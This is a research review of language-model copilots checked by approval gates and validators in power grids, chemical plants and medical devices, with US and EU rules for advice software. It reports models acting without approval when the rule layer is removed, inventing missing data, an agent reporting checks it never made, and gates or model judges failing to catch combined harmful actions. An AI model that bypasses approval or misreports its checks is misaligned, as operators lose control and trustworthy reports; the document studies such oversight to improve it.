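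*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype copilot built at Argonne National Laboratory. The researchers tested it with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on standard test networks. One task was optimal power flow, or finding the cheapest generation schedule that respects the grid's limits. All six models completed this task every time on a network of 118 buses.

The models did not fully agree on a second task, naming the five lines whose loss would do the most damage. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini chose one different line and reported 165 percent. Either the other models missed the worst case, or GPT-5 Mini gave a wrong answer despite having a solver behind it. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have taken a different approach or found additional stress, but do not explain further. The network has only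 186 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could simulate the loss of each and sort the overloads. GridMind instead left the ranking to the language model's judgement.

Numbers taken directly from the solver can also be wrong. In one example, GridMind reported 3,868 megawatts of generation for a load of 4,242 megawatts. Generation has to cover the load plus losses, so 374 megawatts were unaccounted for. The solver still reported success, and a checking program gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. The model's answer did mention the gap and list possible causes. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* quotes Kim as promising that all numerical results are verified before the user sees them, but this example doesn't fully support that promise.

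*Grid-Mind* (2026), a different system with almost the same name, uses the same division of labour to study how a new connection would affect the grid. It passed 49 of its developers' 56 test scenarios. A language model can also request the wrong calculation, which a solver cannot correct. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told Khuhro's panel that language models invent data categories and sometimes write a query in the wrong language.

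### Permitted tools and approval gates

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, measured how often a model makes that mistake, and how far surrounding software can contain it. Their study, from September 2026, uses a digital twin of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines. A layer of ordinary software stands between the language model and the twin and handles each request in five stages:

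1. The model may return only a request for a tool or a final answer. The layer rejects anything else.
2. The layer compares the request with a list of nine permitted tools. Two find and fetch data, two retrieve notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. It also rejects invalid inputs, such as an impossible date.
3. Three of the tools, the simulated loss of a line and the two forecasts, are behind an approval gate. The operator has to confirm the request on screen, and a "yes" typed into the chat does not count. Each approval works once, for that user, tool and set of inputs, and by default expires after five minutes.
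4. Ordinary programs do the calculation. The layer passes the model a short summary in which every value has a label, such as F1.
5. The model writes its answer with labels in place of numbers, and the layer fills in the values, units and times. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the summary instead.

The model can take up to five steps per request, after which the layer forces a final answer. The layer also logs every step, a record many companies lack. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

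Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including requests with missing data, failing services and attempts to trick the model. They ran the set five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, for a total of 590 runs. The model chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5 percent of the runs that tested this, and completed 93.7 percent of all tasks. No run broke the layer's four rules: the model could use only permitted tools, it could take at most five steps, it needed approval for gated actions, and only the layer could fill in numbers in the results. A separate set of 1,416 runs with four models also broke none of these rules, and the models' success rates ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent.

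None of the 1,416 runs produced a violation, which gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 99.8 percent on the rate of compliance (0.05^(1/n) for n runs). The formula assumes independent runs, but these repeat the same tasks, so Mylonas and colleagues apply the bound only to their benchmark. A perfect score is also less surprising than it looks because fixed software checks every request, so the test is mainly a search for bugs in that software.

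In 11 runs the model itself chose the wrong data or inputs. For example, it answered a question about wind power with the solar figures, or simulated an adjacent hour instead of the one requested. Every number in those answers was a real result and correctly labelled, but it answered a different question from the one the operator had asked. An operator could notice this by reading the labels, but might miss it when in a hurry.

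Mylonas and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing the rule layer and, separately, by replacing the language model with a simple program that matches requests to tools by fixed rules. They ran each version through the tasks three times.

| Measure | Full system | No rule layer | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved gated action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
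| Right tool, ordinary requests | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary requests completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, the model carried out the gated action in all 45 runs that called for approval, but the users in those tasks had mostly asked for the action, and nothing remained to stop it. The missing-data tasks are better evidence against relying on the model's own caution, because in all 30 of those runs it made up values instead of reporting that there were none.

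The version without a language model did better than the table suggests. It failed all 12 tasks that needed two tools in sequence because its designers had built it to choose only one. On the 50 ordinary tasks that needed a single tool, it got 48 right (96 percent), while the language model completed 94 percent of such runs in the main test. The benchmark therefore shows no gain in accuracy from the language model on routine questions, although the tasks came from templates, which suit fixed rules, and real operators would phrase things less predictably.

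The tests also did not reproduce the conditions of a working control room. The twin used stored measurements and divided the country's total load equally among 20 points on the network, which no real grid does. It calculated voltages and overloads properly, but the results may not match the actual state of the Greek grid. None of the nine tools can open a circuit breaker or change a power station's output, so the approval gate protected only simulations and forecasts. The study also assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the layer itself.

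No operators took part, and a script approved the model's proposals in their place. The study therefore shows that the gate waits for approval, but not that an operator would consider a proposal before approving it. In three runs, the user asked to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The gate correctly held each proposal for approval, but only a person who compared it with the original request would have caught the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to have operators work with and without the assistant in a simulated control room, and to measure whether they notice when it has used the wrong data.

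## How are language models used in chemical plants, and how are their proposals checked?

In published research on chemical plants, a language model suggests how to recover from a fault and a validator checks the suggestion. The researchers expect the model to make some mistakes and rely on the validator to catch them. Experiments from 2026 only partly support this approach. Validators stopped some harmful actions, but plants also shut down after a series of actions that had each passed the check, and the more capable models often did about as well without a check.

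All of these experiments used simulated plants, so they do not show what tools operators use at working refineries. Industry does take part in the research. ABB, which makes control systems, helps fund the Imperial College London laboratory behind several of the experiments, according to the acknowledgements in *From Detection to Action*. Khalid Alhazmi, who ran another, works for the chemical company SABIC. The tank controller that Bye describes did run at a chemical plant, but it was not a language model.

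### From fault to response

*From Detection to Action* tested the whole cycle on two simulated units. One is a stirred reactor whose contents give off heat, which a cooling jacket has to remove. Suppose its cooling valve sticks almost closed:

1. Statistical software notices that the measurements have left their normal range and reports the fault. The language model takes no part in this.
2. A search program looks up the fault in a knowledge graph, a map of the links between the plant's equipment, operating states, faults and limits. It gives the model the parts that matter here.
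3. The model proposes new setpoints, the targets that the automatic controllers aim for. In this reactor they are the temperature, the liquid level and the inflow.
4. A digital twin simulates the reactor with the fault and the new setpoints. Fixed rules then check whether it recovers in time and stays within its limits.
5. If it does not, the model receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, up to a limit of five.
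6. When a proposal passes, the controllers receive the new setpoints. If none passes, a fixed fallback policy takes over.

No operator took part. In a copilot, the sixth step would be to show the proposal to an operator, perhaps with an approval gate like the one in the Greek grid study.

GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response to the stuck valve in all ten runs, usually after about two rejections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, and none of its runs recovered after a rejection. Over three different reactor faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30, with average run times of 52 and 43 seconds. For one of these faults, fouled cooling surfaces, a successful response was to feed the reactor more slowly, which produces less heat but also less product.

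The other unit pumps liquid between four tanks, and the model chooses which valves and pumps to switch on. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. The published totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which probably include ten runs without a fault. GPT-4o-mini never left out a device it needed. Its typical mistake was to switch on the main pump, which was wearing out, along with the right equipment.

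Both models are small and old by now, so their failures are more informative than their success rates, which are a poor guide to current models. Feedback corrected small mistakes, but a model that had misdiagnosed the fault kept making similar proposals until it ran out of attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend that a rejection name the limit, the size of the violation and the device involved, because models correct their proposals much faster with that information. They also suggest stopping when the same kind of failure recurs, instead of after a fixed number of attempts.

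### Three kinds of validator

A validator can check a proposal against written rules, simulate it, or have a second language model assess it. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared all three methods on one plant.

| Validator | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Reviewed lists of permitted actions, required evidence and procedure steps | Forbidden commands, missing evidence, skipped steps | Harmful effects of a permitted action; hazards without a rule |
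| Simulation in a digital twin | An accurate model of the plant, its present state and the fault | Actions that break a limit within the simulated period | Faults outside the model; harm that develops later |
| Second language model | A description of the situation and criteria for judging it | Mistakes that are visible in the description | Mistakes that both models make; effects that someone has to calculate |

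*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework of written rules for checking a model's proposals, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad action. A model might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling and then recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds its authority. Under the framework, the model must fill in a structured record for each proposal, which then has to pass a series of gates. The first four check whether the record is complete, whether its evidence is valid, whether it addresses the hazard, and whether the procedures allow the action in the plant's present state. An optional fifth gate simulates the result. A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, so a good explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor.

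The simulation gate in *OperAItor* looks 30 minutes ahead and measures how close the plant comes to its protective limits. For a variable with an upper limit, the remaining margin is

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

where L is the limit, s the simulated value and s₀ the normal value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The distillation column, for example, normally runs at 1.0 bar and shuts down at 1.35 bar, so at 1.14 bar it has 0.6 of its margin left. The gate rejects a proposal if the plant would cross a limit, or if the smallest margin would be more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. If doing nothing leaves 0.6, the gate rejects an action that leaves 0.3, even though the column would not shut down.

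Vyas and Mercangöz also tested a digital twin without the rules. This validator looks for a proposal that restores normal operation, and if it finds none, it may choose the one that improves most on doing nothing. The second language model, which has no simulation, is another call to the same model with instructions to judge whether the proposal fits the fault, moves the plant in the right direction and keeps it within its limits.

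### Twenty faults at an imaginary acetone plant

The plant in *OperAItor* is hypothetical. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the remaining liquid. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, a standby for each of five pumps, and 11 protective functions that the language model can't override. The model can issue up to three commands at once, such as starting a standby pump, changing a setpoint or reducing the feed.

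The benchmark has 20 scenarios, half with one fault and half with two or three. If no model acts, the plant stops in 18 of them. In those 18, each fault lasts past the point when the plant would have stopped, so a model can't succeed just by waiting. The table gives the number of stops for each model and validator, with the average time per decision in brackets.

| Validator | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
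|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (8 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (76 s) | 13 (138 s) |
| Second language model | 6 (20 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (66 s) | 15 (164 s) |
| Digital twin | 7 (118 s) | 7 (336 s) | 7 (405 s) | 12 (109 s) |
| Written rules | 5 (28 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (90 s) |
| Rules and simulation | 7 (99 s) | 7 (398 s) | 7 (361 s) | 9 (191 s) |

For the first three models, the validator made little difference. Each set-up ran only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops could be chance. Most of the remaining stops came from seven scenarios in which nearly every set-up failed to keep the plant running. Three involved a leak in the drum that collects condensed liquid, and four involved a loss of cooling in the column's condenser. In a separate analysis of the cooling losses, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of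 actions might have worked, but the validator can only check what the model proposes.

The written rules cut the number of stops from 13 to 7 for Llama, the smallest model. This seems to be the best evidence for checking, but rejecting bad proposals can't explain how Llama's behavior changed in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. Without a validator, Llama issued no command in those scenarios, so there was nothing to reject. With the rules, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The structured record, the feedback or the planning step that came with the rules may have prompted it to act. The experiment does not separate these explanations, as Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge.

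Validators had a clearer effect when GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. It stopped the plant in nine scenarios without a validator and in five with either the digital twin or the written rules. In one scenario, the drum leaked and the unchecked model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without any intervention. With the twin, the system reduced the feed and the amount of liquid drawn from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

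Under the same conditions, adding a second language model as a judge increased the number of stops from nine to 11. The judge approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. A judge that is the same model as the proposer is also likely to make the same mistakes.

Vyas and Mercangöz also calculate that the validated set-ups of the first three models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. About 90 percent of that loss comes from a fixed charge of $20,000 that they assumed for each stop, so the dollar figures add little information beyond the number of stops.

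The decision times matter more, because the simulation paused while the model and the validator worked. If the pump that returns condensed liquid to the column fails, this plant stops about seven minutes later. Mistral with the digital twin averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision, so on a running plant its answer would probably have come too late. GPT-5 nano with the written rules averaged 28 seconds.

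Part of the delay came from running the three open models on a local graphics processor, where a single call took 22 to 115 seconds. Plants that switch to local models to keep their data on site may face similar delays. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026) describes such a switch from an online to an offline model. Faster hardware would shorten the calls, but the twin's simulations also take time. They took about 80 percent of the decision time with GPT-5 nano, which ran in the cloud.

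### Safe steps that add up to a shutdown

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a benchmark for control engineers since 1993. Material circulates between the plant's vessels, so a change in one can disturb another hours later. The validator applied fixed limits and then simulated each proposed action for six hours. The simulation started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance under way, so a failure in this experiment can't be due to a poor simulation.

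Alhazmi tested Claude Sonnet-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 39 runs of 48 simulated hours for each of the four setups. Three of the 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown. In one of these, the feed composition was varying in a way that the ordinary controllers could handle alone, and the reactor pressure was close to normal. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions in under six hours, including a 25 percent cut in production. The actions caused slow swings in the liquid levels, and seven hours after the last one, a vessel had drained far enough to trigger the shutdown.

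All five actions had passed the check. The validator examined each action separately over six hours, but the three shutdowns resulted from several actions combined and came between 11 and 22 hours into their runs. Alhazmi says in one place that the validator rejected nothing in any of the three runs, and in another that it vetoed two proposals in one of them.

The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right response was to do nothing, despite an instruction to show restraint and an accurate forecast of what would happen without intervention. Only one of these interventions caused a shutdown. But a validator that checks only whether an action is safe will approve useless actions that are harmless, and operators then have to spend time on them.

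If a model fails to act when it should, a validator has no proposal to check. When the plant was supposed to switch to a different product grade, Sonnet-5 at high effort took no action in any of three runs and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary it received listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade in all three runs.

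Sonnet-5 at high effort completed all 39 runs without a shutdown, and did so again when Alhazmi switched the validator off. With the validator on, the simulation rejected no proposals in 468 decisions, and the fixed limits rejected three. The experiment shows that the validator was rarely needed with this model, but it doesn't show whether the validator would have stopped a dangerous proposal.

Conventional automatic control and a simple program with nine alarm rules also completed all 39 runs, so the language model was not necessary to keep the plant running. Conventional control made 1,123 cubic metres of product per run, compared with 999 to 1,058 for the language models. The models were better at explaining what had gone wrong. Sonnet-5's final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 runs, compared with three for the rule program. However, Sonnet-5's first diagnosis was right in only ten. These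 results favour using the model to suggest causes to an operator over letting it run the plant.

### A gate that lets the plant drift

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found another way for a series of approved steps to go wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and a gate simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead. One product should contain 1 percent of the lighter component, and the gate allowed up to 3 percent. After a sudden rise in the feed, the model mistook the drifting measurement for a new target in six of ten runs and moved the setpoint along with it.

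The gate accepted the early steps because each was safe for the next half hour, and it began rejecting them only near the limit. In one example, the column was heading for 69 percent without the gate. With the gate, the worst accumulated error over the ten runs fell from 11.5 to 0.8, but the column never returned to its target, because the gate replaces a rejected proposal with the last one it accepted, which had also drifted by then. Adding one instruction to the prompt to clarify the target prevented the drift in all ten repeat runs.

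The gate also rejected many harmless proposals. Of 590 rejections in the main test, 534 happened because the purity target for the other product was 99 percent, the same as the gate's upper limit. The column tends to settle a few hundredths of a percentage point above its target, which the gate counted as a violation. In 221 cases it rejected the correct target and then put the same target back, though 318 of its rejections did replace a wrong target with the right one. At one operating point it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, so none of them could start. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit.

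Even a perfect gate would not make a language model the best choice for this job. Model predictive control, a conventional method that calculates its moves from equations, did about ten times better than the ungated language model when the feed changed during normal operation. But the language model did almost three times better at bringing the column to its target from unusual starting conditions, where the simplified equations no longer fit.

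### When the check relies on the same mistake

Researchers often propose language models for faults that nobody has written control logic for. Simulation is weakest on these faults because, as *From Detection to Action* points out, a digital twin can test a remedy only against faults that someone has modelled in advance. If the fault is new, a plan may work in the simulation but fail on the real plant, whose condition is different.

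None of the experiments measured how much harm this would do, because the twins in *OperAItor* and in the studies by Alhazmi and Rosenthal were exact copies of the simulated plants. The twin in *OperAItor* contained the true fault even when the diagnosis was wrong. The rule-based diagnosis program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. A twin of a real plant would have to rely on such a diagnosis, so in the other six scenarios it would have tested the remedy against the wrong fault.

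A faulty sensor can cause errors in both the model's proposal and the validator's check. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The controller tries to hold the reading at 3.0 bar, which pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the first protective function acts. In the experiment, the twin and the protective functions used the true pressure. At a real plant, the twin would start from sensor readings, and with this one it would wrongly show plenty of margin. Other measurements can reveal the problem, and the statistical monitoring in *OperAItor* detected a fault of this kind within a minute. But the diagnosis sometimes confused a biased pressure sensor with a blocked vent, which needs a different response.

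Written rules offer some protection because they can require someone to verify a measurement before changing a setpoint. But in *OperAItor*, the language model itself records which checks it has performed. The Korean reactor agent sometimes reported checks it had not made, so instrument data or a person needs to confirm that the required checks took place.

Rules also cover only what their writers anticipated. Misra and colleagues warn that a missing procedure or a wrong limit in the plant's profile can produce a misleading verdict. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their gates with one deliberately improper proposal for each of the 20 scenarios. The gates stopped 12 and let eight through. They stopped attempts to bypass protection, actions without the required evidence and setpoint changes with missing procedure steps. The test was too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that a proposal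 can pass every rule and still be improper.

An unreliable model is therefore acceptable only if the check on it is reliable for the fault at hand, uses information that the fault has not corrupted, and predicts far enough ahead to include the combined effect of several actions. A plant can meet these conditions for familiar faults, such as a failed pump with a working standby. But Vyas and colleagues note that a fixed rule or conventional software is the better tool when the possible faults are few and well understood. This leaves a fairly small set of cases where a language model is both useful and easy to check.

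### Giving the model less to do

*LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes keeping the language model out of live operation. The model would read the plant's documents once and list which control action affects which measurement, in what direction and after what delay. Engineers could correct the list before a conventional machine-learning controller trained with it. An error in the list would still affect the controller, but people would have time to find it, whereas they may have only minutes to check a live proposal. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not yet report results.

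Alhazmi would keep the model in live operation but block its actions whenever the simulation shows that the plant will stay within its limits and on target without them. He tested a cautious version of this block with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios. With this block, the system could run without handing control to an operator 41 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. The rest of the time, an operator would have to run a plant whose settings the model may already have changed.

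## What is known about language models and the operation of medical devices?

In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Researchers have tried language models as advisers on ventilator settings, dialysis alarms and insulin doses, but they used simulated patients, past records or written questions, so the advice did not reach a patient.

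### One patient, often one operator

A bedside nurse is part of a control loop, like a plant operator, but has less support. Members of a reactor crew can challenge one another's diagnosis, while a nurse often runs a patient's ventilator, pumps and monitors alone, and sometimes nobody is in the room. *Remote Monitoring of Sustained Low-Efficiency Dialysis (SLED) Machines in Intensive Care Unit* describes a hospital where dialysis staff charted the machines every two hours and were not always present when an alarm sounded. In 2015 the hospital introduced a system that alerts them remotely. If a language model assistant gives bad advice in such a setting, there may be no second person to object.

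A plant's procedures tell the crew what to do with that plant, whereas a medical device manufacturer's instructions explain how the machine works and how to clear its alarms but leave the clinician to decide how to treat a particular patient. Staff also set many alarm limits by hand for each patient. A high-pressure alarm on a ventilator may mean that the patient's lungs have stiffened, or only that someone set a tight limit. An assistant with access to the manual but not the limits cannot distinguish between the two.

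Medical devices have their own protective functions. *Performance Comparison of a Neural Network and a Regression Linear Model* reports that dialysis machines alert the operator to problems such as abnormal blood pressure or blood loss and halt treatment if necessary, but usually only once the problem has occurred or is imminent. Most patients can go without dialysis for a while, but a ventilated patient may survive only minutes without air, so staff cannot rely on shutting the machine down as a reactor crew can. If the ventilator fails, someone has to pump air into the patient's lungs by hand.

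### Ventilator settings

Staff who run a ventilator choose settings such as the size of each breath, the number of breaths per minute and the share of oxygen. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs fill with fluid and stiffen. Larger breaths and higher pressures bring in more oxygen and clear more carbon dioxide, but they can also injure the lungs. Most AI research on ventilators uses machine learning other than language models, and *Artificial intelligence in ARDS* describes most systems that recommend settings as proofs of concept. Two studies from overlapping teams in Shanghai used language models to recommend settings.

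Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, built an assistant that handles each adjustment in five steps:

1. Language models read the patient's measurements, the current settings and, if available, a picture of the pressure and flow curves, and summarise what is abnormal.
2. They set a goal for the current phase of treatment and decide whether to change anything at all.
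3. If a change seems necessary, they propose a ventilation mode and a few new settings.
4. Fixed software checks the proposal against safety rules and the limits of the ventilator and its mode.
5. The clinician accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system uses the clinician's reasons to revise only the step at fault.

Clinicians rated proposals for 100 adjustments taken from past intensive care records. GPT-5.2 scored 2.43 out of 5 for safety alone and 4.46 inside this workflow. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 4.12 inside the workflow, so the surrounding software mattered more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues did not test the workflow without its fixed safety check, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the check and how much from dividing up the task.

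They also report only average ratings, not the share of unsafe proposals. With one rating per proposal, an average of 4.46 could in principle include 13 proposals with the lowest possible score.

In a second test, the assistant predicted the next settings clinicians recorded, using 7,447 entries from several intensive care centres. The workflow cut GPT-5.2's mean squared error by 70 percent. But agreement with past clinicians is a limited measure of quality, because some of their choices may have been poor and the records don't show how patients would have responded to different settings.

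The assistant also learns each clinician's habits from the proposals they accept, such as whether they prefer small or bold steps. Over 100 adjustments with a single clinician, rejections became less frequent. The advice may have improved, or the assistant may have learned to propose what that clinician would have done anyway. In the second case, a nurse or doctor working alone would lose some of the benefit of a second opinion.

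Small models on a local graphics card took about five minutes per adjustment, and up to 7 percent of runs failed to finish. That delay is acceptable for a planned change of settings but far too long if a breathing tube has come loose.

The other Shanghai study, *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used no patient records. GPT-4o-mini set the ventilators of 100 virtual ARDS patients for 24 simulated hours each, with new settings every 30 minutes. The model played two "experts" who proposed settings, three critics who judged them for lung protection, oxygen supply and blood acidity, and a coordinator who made the choice. Hao and colleagues describe the system as decision support for a human, but no clinician took part.

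In severe cases, the patient's blood became dangerously acidic (a pH below 7.15) at a rate of 8 percent, compared with 37 percent when GPT-4o-mini received only a few worked examples and 28 percent when it was told to reason step by step. Breaths exceeded the volume limit at a rate of 1.2 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for the version with worked examples. According to the abstract, the method also outperformed reinforcement learning and classical controllers, but the main results compare only ways of using the same language model.

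Removing the critic for lung protection raised the oxygen score in severe cases from 2,181 to 2,296 but lowered the score for lung mechanics from 161 to 68. A clinician who watched only the oxygen reading would have seen an improvement while the ventilator put more strain on the lungs.

Another copy of the language model audited each stage. For severely ill patients, it intervened in 11.5 percent of plans and corrected 94 percent of the problems it found, though these figures leave out any problems it missed. Hao and colleagues want hardware limits, such as pressure valves, to override the model in every case, and do not propose relying on the audit at the bedside.

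General-purpose models can also get the basic physiology wrong. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), a collection of faults that clinicians provoked, includes an answer from Llama 3.1 70B about a ventilated patient with pneumonia and too much carbon dioxide in the blood. The model advised faster breathing and smaller breaths, down from 450 millilitres to between 350 and 400, and expected both changes to lower the carbon dioxide. The second does the opposite. The amount of fresh air that reaches the working part of the lungs each minute is

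V = f (V_T − V_D)

where f is the number of breaths per minute, V_T the volume of each breath, and V_D the part that only fills the airways, about 150 millilitres in an adult. Cutting the breath from 450 to 350 millilitres reduces the useful part from 300 to 200, so the patient would have to breathe half as fast again just to stay level. Smaller breaths can still be right, because they protect the lungs. The advice therefore looks sensible, and a reader has to check the reason given for it to find the mistake.

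*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. Another machine-learning model estimates whether a patient would do better on high-flow oxygen or on a ventilator with a mask, and the language model brings in the clinical guidelines.

### Dialysis alarms, insulin doses and manuals

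The clearest test of language models on device alarms is a 2024 study, *Personalized Medicine Transformed*. Two kidney specialists chose 50 questions about alarms on the slow dialysis machines used in intensive care, put each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twice, and compared the answers with a key written by specialists. GPT-4 got 90 percent right in the first round and 94 percent in the second, while GPT-3.5 got 86 and 84 percent. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and current models may do better. The study did not separate harmless wrong answers from dangerous ones. GPT-4's results agreed between rounds for 92 percent of the questions, so a nurse who asked again could get a different answer about the same alarm.

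The common danger with insulin is giving a dose without accounting for the previous one. Suppose a child's blood glucose is 250 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. The child needs three units. If two units from the last dose are still working, the child needs only one more, and taking three could cause dangerously low blood glucose. Many insulin pumps track the insulin still working, called insulin on board, and subtract it when calculating a dose.

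Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, asked language models questions a parent might ask about a child with high glucose. A response failed if it advised giving insulin without a clear warning about insulin on board. All four models tested through a programming interface and both tested as chatbots gave some failing responses. The failure rate depended on what the question mentioned about meals, earlier doses and treatment. A parent who doesn't mention the last dose may therefore get worse advice when the warning is most important.

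Two other studies concern insulin or diabetes treatment without a pump. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, gave ChatGPT the data of 60 past patients with diabetes in pregnancy. Its starting insulin doses were on average 13.3 units a day higher than those clinicians had prescribed, but the effect of the higher doses can't be determined from past records. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* reports that 32 of 300 treatment recommendations were judged potentially risky by at least one of five specialists, even though the developers had trained the models further on patient records.

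Answering questions from a manual looks like the safest use, since staff can read the cited page. Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, built such a tool for a Japanese hospital's nuclear medicine manual. They chose retrieval because hospitals revise these documents often, and retraining a model each time is impractical. Instructions for use are also revised too often for retraining to be practical. Two software versions of the same infusion pump may handle an alarm differently, and an assistant that retrieves the instructions for the wrong version will then give a wrong answer, even though the page it cites is real.

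### When advice software counts as a device

In the United States, software that advises on treatment is normally a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A law of 2016 exempts some of it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January, which replaced guidance from 2022. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

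1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as single test results, clinical guidelines or approved device labelling.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

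The agency's examples show how these criteria apply around equipment.

| Software | Device? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood tests | No, if staff can review the basis | Single results and a choice of options |
| Warns staff when hourly pulse and oxygen readings worsen | Yes | Repeated measurements and an urgent decision |
| Draws up a radiotherapy plan from scans for a clinician to review | Yes | Analyses images and gives a specific directive |
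| Calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose | Yes | Advises a patient on an urgent decision |

As the radiotherapy example shows, a clinician's review does not by itself exempt a copilot. FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. It adds that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. The guidance sets no time limit in minutes. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, while software that advises on fluids from daily blood tests can be exempt.

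By these criteria, the assistant that Li and colleagues built would be a device, since it reads the ventilator's pressure and flow curves. A tool that finds a page in a pump's instructions for a planned task would probably not be. The same tool would be harder to exempt if its maker intended it for use during an alarm. Because the criteria depend on intended use, they do little to regulate a nurse typing an alarm code into a general chatbot.

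Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list was a device. Under the 2026 revision, FDA intends not to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this concession, and they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The law firm Covington (2026) sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Covington's reading fits bedside equipment better, because the concession does not cover urgent decisions or software that analyses signals.

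The European Union has no matching exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, which an outside body has to assess before sale. The software is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that recommends ventilator settings would belong near the top of this scale, because wrong settings can kill.

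### The FDA and generative AI

The January guidance mentions AI only in passing. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records an earlier meeting where the agency's outside advisers discussed generative AI in more detail. They recommended that makers report hallucination rates, the severity of errors, and whether a device gives the same result when a task is repeated, which GPT-4 did not always do with the dialysis alarms. They recognised that makers using another company's model may be unable to supply some of this information, and warned that human-like answers could lead people to rely on a device too much.

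The committee considered a trained human in the loop essential to safety, but the agency's own view is that urgent situations leave too little time to review advice, and a ventilator alarm is one such situation. The committee did not consider training sufficient. It also wanted hospitals and manufacturers to keep monitoring devices after release, including how often clinicians correct the devices' errors.

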